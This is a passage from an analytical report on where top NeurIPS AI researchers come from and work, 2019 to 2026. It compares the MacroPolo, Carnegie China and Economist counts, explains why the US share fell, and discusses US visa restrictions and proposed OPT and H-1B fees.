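Many would probably go somewhere else. CSET's *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent*, a survey of people with AI doctorates from American universities, found that those who had left the United States thought it quite likely that they would move to yet another country. Sheehan and Zhuang provide a direct but very small test. Of the 100 Chinese-origin researchers in the sample who were at American institutions, 13 had left by 2025, ten for Chinese institutions and three for institutions elsewhere. With r at 10/13,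 the lead would shrink by 58%. But those 13 were not expelled, and people who are forced to leave may choose differently from people who want to go home. MacroPolo wrote that restrictions would help both US allies and competitors to attract these researchers, which does not fit well with the assumption that they would all return to where they had studied.

The headquarters rule also complicates the result. If an engineer lost their US visa, their American employer could offer them a job in London or Beijing. The Tracker would still count them as working for an American institution, so the 59% would not reflect part of the United States' loss of talent.

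The hypothetical cases also assume that researchers would do equally good work after returning. Robert Yan, a former Google employee who moved back to China to join an AI start-up, told the New York Times that he had "far less freedom" there and needed a reason for every task. One person's experience proves little, but a researcher in that position may well stop writing NeurIPS papers, which would make China's gain smaller than calculated.

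MacroPolo's cases, however, only move researchers who were already in the United States and leave out later students who might decide not to apply. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, said in June 2020 that applications from Chinese researchers had already fallen significantly. CSET found that 60% of non-citizens with AI doctorates working in the United States had run into significant difficulties with the immigration system, and that 77% of those said the difficulties made them more likely to leave. Over several years, the United States could lose more AI talent through such effects than through a single round of cancelled visas.

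China's position could also improve without any change in American policy. In January 2021, Hsu predicted that China's shares would rise over the coming decades as its schools and universities improved and its high-tech economy grew.

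## What later counts show, 2022 to 2026

Analysts repeated the Tracker's count for two later conferences, and Sheehan followed up on some of the researchers in the original sample. By 2025 China had passed the United States as the largest employer of NeurIPS authors, although few of the Chinese researchers already in America had left.

### Tracker 2.0

MacroPolo's second edition, Tracker 2.0, covered authors at NeurIPS 2022. It is dated 2023, but MIT Technology Review (2024) reported it as new in March of the following year. MacroPolo found that the share of researchers of Chinese origin had risen from 29% to 47% in three years. About 18% had American first degrees, according to WRAL TechWire's *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S*, so the American share had hardly changed. Sheehan and Zhuang report that the share working at American institutions fell from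 59% to 42%, while the share at Chinese institutions rose from 11% to 28%.

The breakdown by origin suggests that the US share of researchers fell for some reason other than Chinese researchers no longer coming. Researchers of American and Chinese origin together made up 75% of those at US institutions in 2022, up from 58%. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* puts the Chinese share at 38%, which leaves 37% for the Americans. Multiplying these figures by 42%, the share of the whole sample at US institutions, gives each group's share of the whole sample.

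| Origin of researchers at US institutions | Share of all top-tier researchers, 2019 | Share of all top-tier researchers, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 15.9% | 16.0% |
| United States | 18.3% | 15.5% |
| All other countries | 24.8% | 10.5% |
| Total | 59% | 42% |

Nearly all of the fall came from researchers who were neither American nor Chinese. By 2022, for example, a fifth of Indian-origin researchers worked in India, up from almost none. Chinese-origin researchers in America kept their share of a conference that had nearly doubled in size, so their number must have nearly doubled too. But the total number of Chinese-origin researchers grew even faster, so the share of them at American institutions dropped from 56% to about 34%.

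MacroPolo closed in 2025, after eight years. Its staff wrote in a closing notice, found on the staff biography page *Yuxi Yuan*, that the Paulson Institute would focus its research on supporting its own programmes, and that the website was now an archive and would carry no new work.

### The hundred researchers

Of the 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in the original sample, Sheehan and Zhuang found 87 still at American institutions in 2025, ten at Chinese ones and three elsewhere. American institutions therefore lost a little over 2% of the group a year. Because the sample had only 100 people, the true share who stayed could be from about 79% to 92%. Sheehan told KrASIA that it was "honestly quite surprising" how well the United States had done.

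Forty-one of the 87 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were still doctoral students or postdocs. Because of the headquarters rule, some of them may have been living abroad.

Of the ten who went to China, two founded companies, two took leading roles at large technology firms and five became professors at top universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and started Moonshot AI in 2023. Its Kimi models are among the best that anyone can download and build on.

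A 2023 CSET study by Sara Abdulla and Husanjot Chahal also has a figure of 87%, which is easy to confuse with Sheehan and Zhuang's. Abdulla and Chahal made three lists of the top 100 AI researchers affiliated with US institutions between 2010 and 2021, ranked by number of papers, by citations and by h-index. (An h-index of 30 means that 30 of a person's papers have at least 30 citations each.) The lists overlapped and contained 217 different people, at least 152 of whom were born or educated abroad. Of these, 87% still had an American affiliation in September 2022, and some of them also held a post in another country.

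The two figures match by coincidence. Only 50 of the 217 came from China, and most of the 217 were late in their careers or retired. Sheehan and Zhuang's 87% is more impressive because their group included people who had been graduate students in 2019, and students are usually freer to move than senior professors.

### Two counts of NeurIPS 2025

The Economist applied MacroPolo's method to a random sample of 600 NeurIPS 2025 papers, which had almost 4,000 authors. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that half of these researchers had begun their careers in China and around 37% now worked there. According to The Economist, 32% worked at American organisations.

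Ma and Binyi Yang continued MacroPolo's series for the Carnegie Endowment, whose Carnegie China centre published their edition in September 2026. NeurIPS had accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors. Ma and Yang traced 10,280 of these people, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026). Their data came from OpenReview, the platform that NeurIPS uses for submissions, where researchers enter their own career histories. Stan's *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (2026) reports that AI coding tools helped to process the records and people checked the results.

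In the Carnegie edition, 57% of the researchers were of Chinese origin and 13% of American origin. China employed 40.6% of them and the United States 34.2%, according to the unrounded figures in The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. Peking University replaced Google at the top of the list of institutions.

A sample of 10,280 has a random error of less than one percentage point. A bigger problem is that Ma and Yang could use only people with full career histories, who may not be typical. The Economist's smaller random sample is a useful check. It has lower shares than the Carnegie edition for both China and the United States, and a higher share for everyone else. But the ratio between the two countries is almost the same, with China employing 1.16 researchers for each one in America by The Economist's count and 1.19 by Carnegie's. The finding that China had moved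 ahead therefore looks solid, though the exact shares are less certain.

A larger share of the authors came from China, and a larger share of those authors worked there. These two changes contributed about equally to China's rise. Ma and Yang put China's retention rate at 69% in 2025, while Sheehan and Zhuang put it at 37% in 2019. If the Chinese-origin share had risen to 57% while retention stayed at 37%, Chinese-origin researchers working in China would have made up 21% of all authors. If only retention had risen, they would have made up 20%. With both changes, they made up 39%.

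That 39% makes up nearly all of China's 40.6%, so China still employed very few researchers from elsewhere. The United States kept 89% of its own graduates, South Korea 77% and Europe 60%.

Some of the people included in China's 69% may still leave, because the figure includes students. City AM reports that nearly half of China's AI researchers are still in education, compared with around 30% in the West.

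In the Carnegie edition's "brain gain" figures for 2025, Ma and Yang report a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States and a net loss of 1,729 for China. Within rounding, these figures match the number of people in the sample who worked in each country minus the number who took a first degree there, so they reflect moves made over whole careers rather than one year's migration.

The same applies to the 30-to-1 ratio, which The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) presents as movement in opposite directions between the two countries. The ratio is the number of Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States for every American-origin researcher working in China. It was 46 to 1 in 2022.

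### Why the American share fell when so few people left

Sheehan and Zhuang followed people who were already in the United States in 2019, but most people in the later counts were not NeurIPS authors then. Scaling up the samples gives rough numbers.

| | NeurIPS 2019 | NeurIPS 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of accepted papers | about 5,000 | 25,677 |
| At US institutions | 59%, or about 2,950 | 34.2%, or about 8,800 |
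| At Chinese institutions | 11%, or about 550 | 40.6%, or about 10,400 |

The number of authors at American institutions roughly tripled, while the number at Chinese ones grew nearly twentyfold. The 2025 figures are based on the assumption that the authors Ma and Yang could not trace resemble those they could. The American number grew even without that assumption, since the traced authors alone include about 3,500 people working in the United States, more than the estimated total for 2019.

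The hundred researchers represent about 740 people at the whole 2019 conference, and the 87 who stayed represent about 640. Even if all 640 had published at NeurIPS 2025, they would have been only about 7% of the authors at American institutions. The ten who went to China represent about 74 people, very few compared with 10,400. The national shares in 2025 therefore depended almost entirely on where newcomers studied and found work.

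Recent graduates may also be more willing to go home than the 2019 group was. The Economist found that 28% of Chinese-origin authors with a foreign graduate degree were back in China in 2025, up from 12% in 2019. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the ten in a hundred, because they include people who studied in Britain or Singapore and people who returned before 2019. But such a large rise is hard to explain unless newer graduates were returning at a higher rate.

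### Where the editions disagree

The studies sometimes give different figures for the same year.

| Measure | The Tracker | Tracker 2.0 | Carnegie edition | The Economist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working outside country of origin, 2019 | 53% | 55% (implied) | – | – |
| Chinese origin, 2022 | – | 47% | 46% | – |
| At US institutions, 2022 | – | 42% | 46% | – |
| At Chinese institutions, 2022 | – | 28% | 27% | – |
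| Chinese-origin researchers working in China, 2022 | – | – | 57% | 58% |
| Chinese origin, 2025 | – | – | 57% | 51% |

Most of the gaps for 2019 and 2022 are a point or two and hardly matter, but the four-point gap in the American share of employment in 2022 is large enough to matter. Missing data can't easily explain it, because leaving out people with unknown employers would normally raise both the American and Chinese shares, and the Chinese share fell. A change in how the analysts assigned employers to countries would fit better, though the percentages alone can't confirm it. If one set of figures used location and the other used headquarters, the American share would differ by several points and the Chinese share by less.

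The choice of 2022 figure affects whether the decline in the American share seems to have slowed. With 42%, the share fell 17 points in the first three years and 8 in the next three. With 46%, it fell 13 points and then 12, which suggests a fairly steady decline.

Each change is safer to take from a single edition, MacroPolo's for 2019 to 2022 and Carnegie's for 2022 to 2025. Even then, changes of three or four points deserve little weight. Ma and Yang report that the Chinese-origin share of researchers working in the United States rose by four points between 2022 and 2025, but The Economist's figure for 2025 is about 35%, below the 38% in Tracker 2.0. It is still unclear whether the share rose after 2022.

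### An unsigned "Version 3.0"

Ma and Yang's Carnegie edition, which they call "v3.0", is easy to confuse with an unsigned page on archivemacropolo.org that is titled "The Global AI Talent Tracker" and also labelled "Version 3.0". The page's figures are very different. According to the page, 59% of elite researchers work at US institutions, and only 11% of China-educated researchers work in China, down from 16% in 2019. The Tracker's own 2019 figure for the share of China-educated researchers working in China was 34%.

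The page's description of its method is also hard to believe. It lists 4,622 researchers drawn from 9,087 accepted papers at three conferences, or about one researcher for every two papers. NeurIPS 2025 alone had more than four authors for every paper. MacroPolo's closing notice, which ruled out new work on the site, appears at the same web address. Some news sites still repeat the page's figures as MacroPolo's. A claim that China keeps only 11% or 16% of its AI researchers probably comes from the page.

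### Visa rules since 2020

Ma and Yang give two likely reasons why more Chinese researchers stay in China. The first is that jobs in the country's AI industry are easier to find. Ma told reporters that pay at Chinese AI companies was now "pretty comparable" to Silicon Valley's, according to The News International. The second is that American visa restrictions make it harder to leave, especially for graduate students in science and engineering. Ma and Yang cite a mid-2020 presidential proclamation that suspended the entry of certain Chinese students and researchers. The restrictions target students from universities with ties to China's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military institutions.

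In a Washington Post article in November 2026, Ma urged the United States to revoke the proclamation, according to *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网).

The counts cannot separate the two causes, but the timing suggests that the proclamation explains only part of the change. China's retention rate had already risen from about a third to 57% by 2022, when the rule had affected only two or three years of new graduate students. Sheehan and Zhuang mention other pressures at the time: long visa delays that began in 2018, travel bans during the pandemic, and criminal cases against Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed. A rule about Chinese students also cannot directly explain why researchers from other countries accounted for most of America's lost share between 2019 and 2022. Abdulla and Chahal describe one obstacle for Indians in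 particular. By late 2022, applicants from India in a common category for skilled workers had waited at least 11 years for permanent residence, compared with about four for Chinese applicants.

More recent proposals would affect every nationality. Stan reports that the Trump administration has proposed a fee of $103,265 for new H-1B visas, the main work visa for skilled employees. The administration also wants to charge for Optional Practical Training, the work permission for recent graduates that politicians considered suspending in 2020. Both programs matter for AI because foreign researchers often go from a student visa to practical training and then to an H-1B.

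The Department of Homeland Security's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026), published on 8 October, proposed a fee of $70,000 for a student's first period of training and $30,000 for any later one. The department says the fees are meant to combat fraud and protect American workers. *DHS Proposes $70,000 Fee for Foreign Student Work Program* (2026) reports that under the existing rules, only graduates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics can work for the full three years after a degree.

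Public comments closed on 9 November, according to NoticeWatch's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026). Two days later, Alonso's *Colleges Say OPT Fee Would Cost Tens of Millions* (2026) reported that dozens of colleges had objected, saying that they could not afford the fee and that passing it on to students would create a "pay-to-play" system. The fee was then still a proposal, and graduates could keep working under the existing rules.
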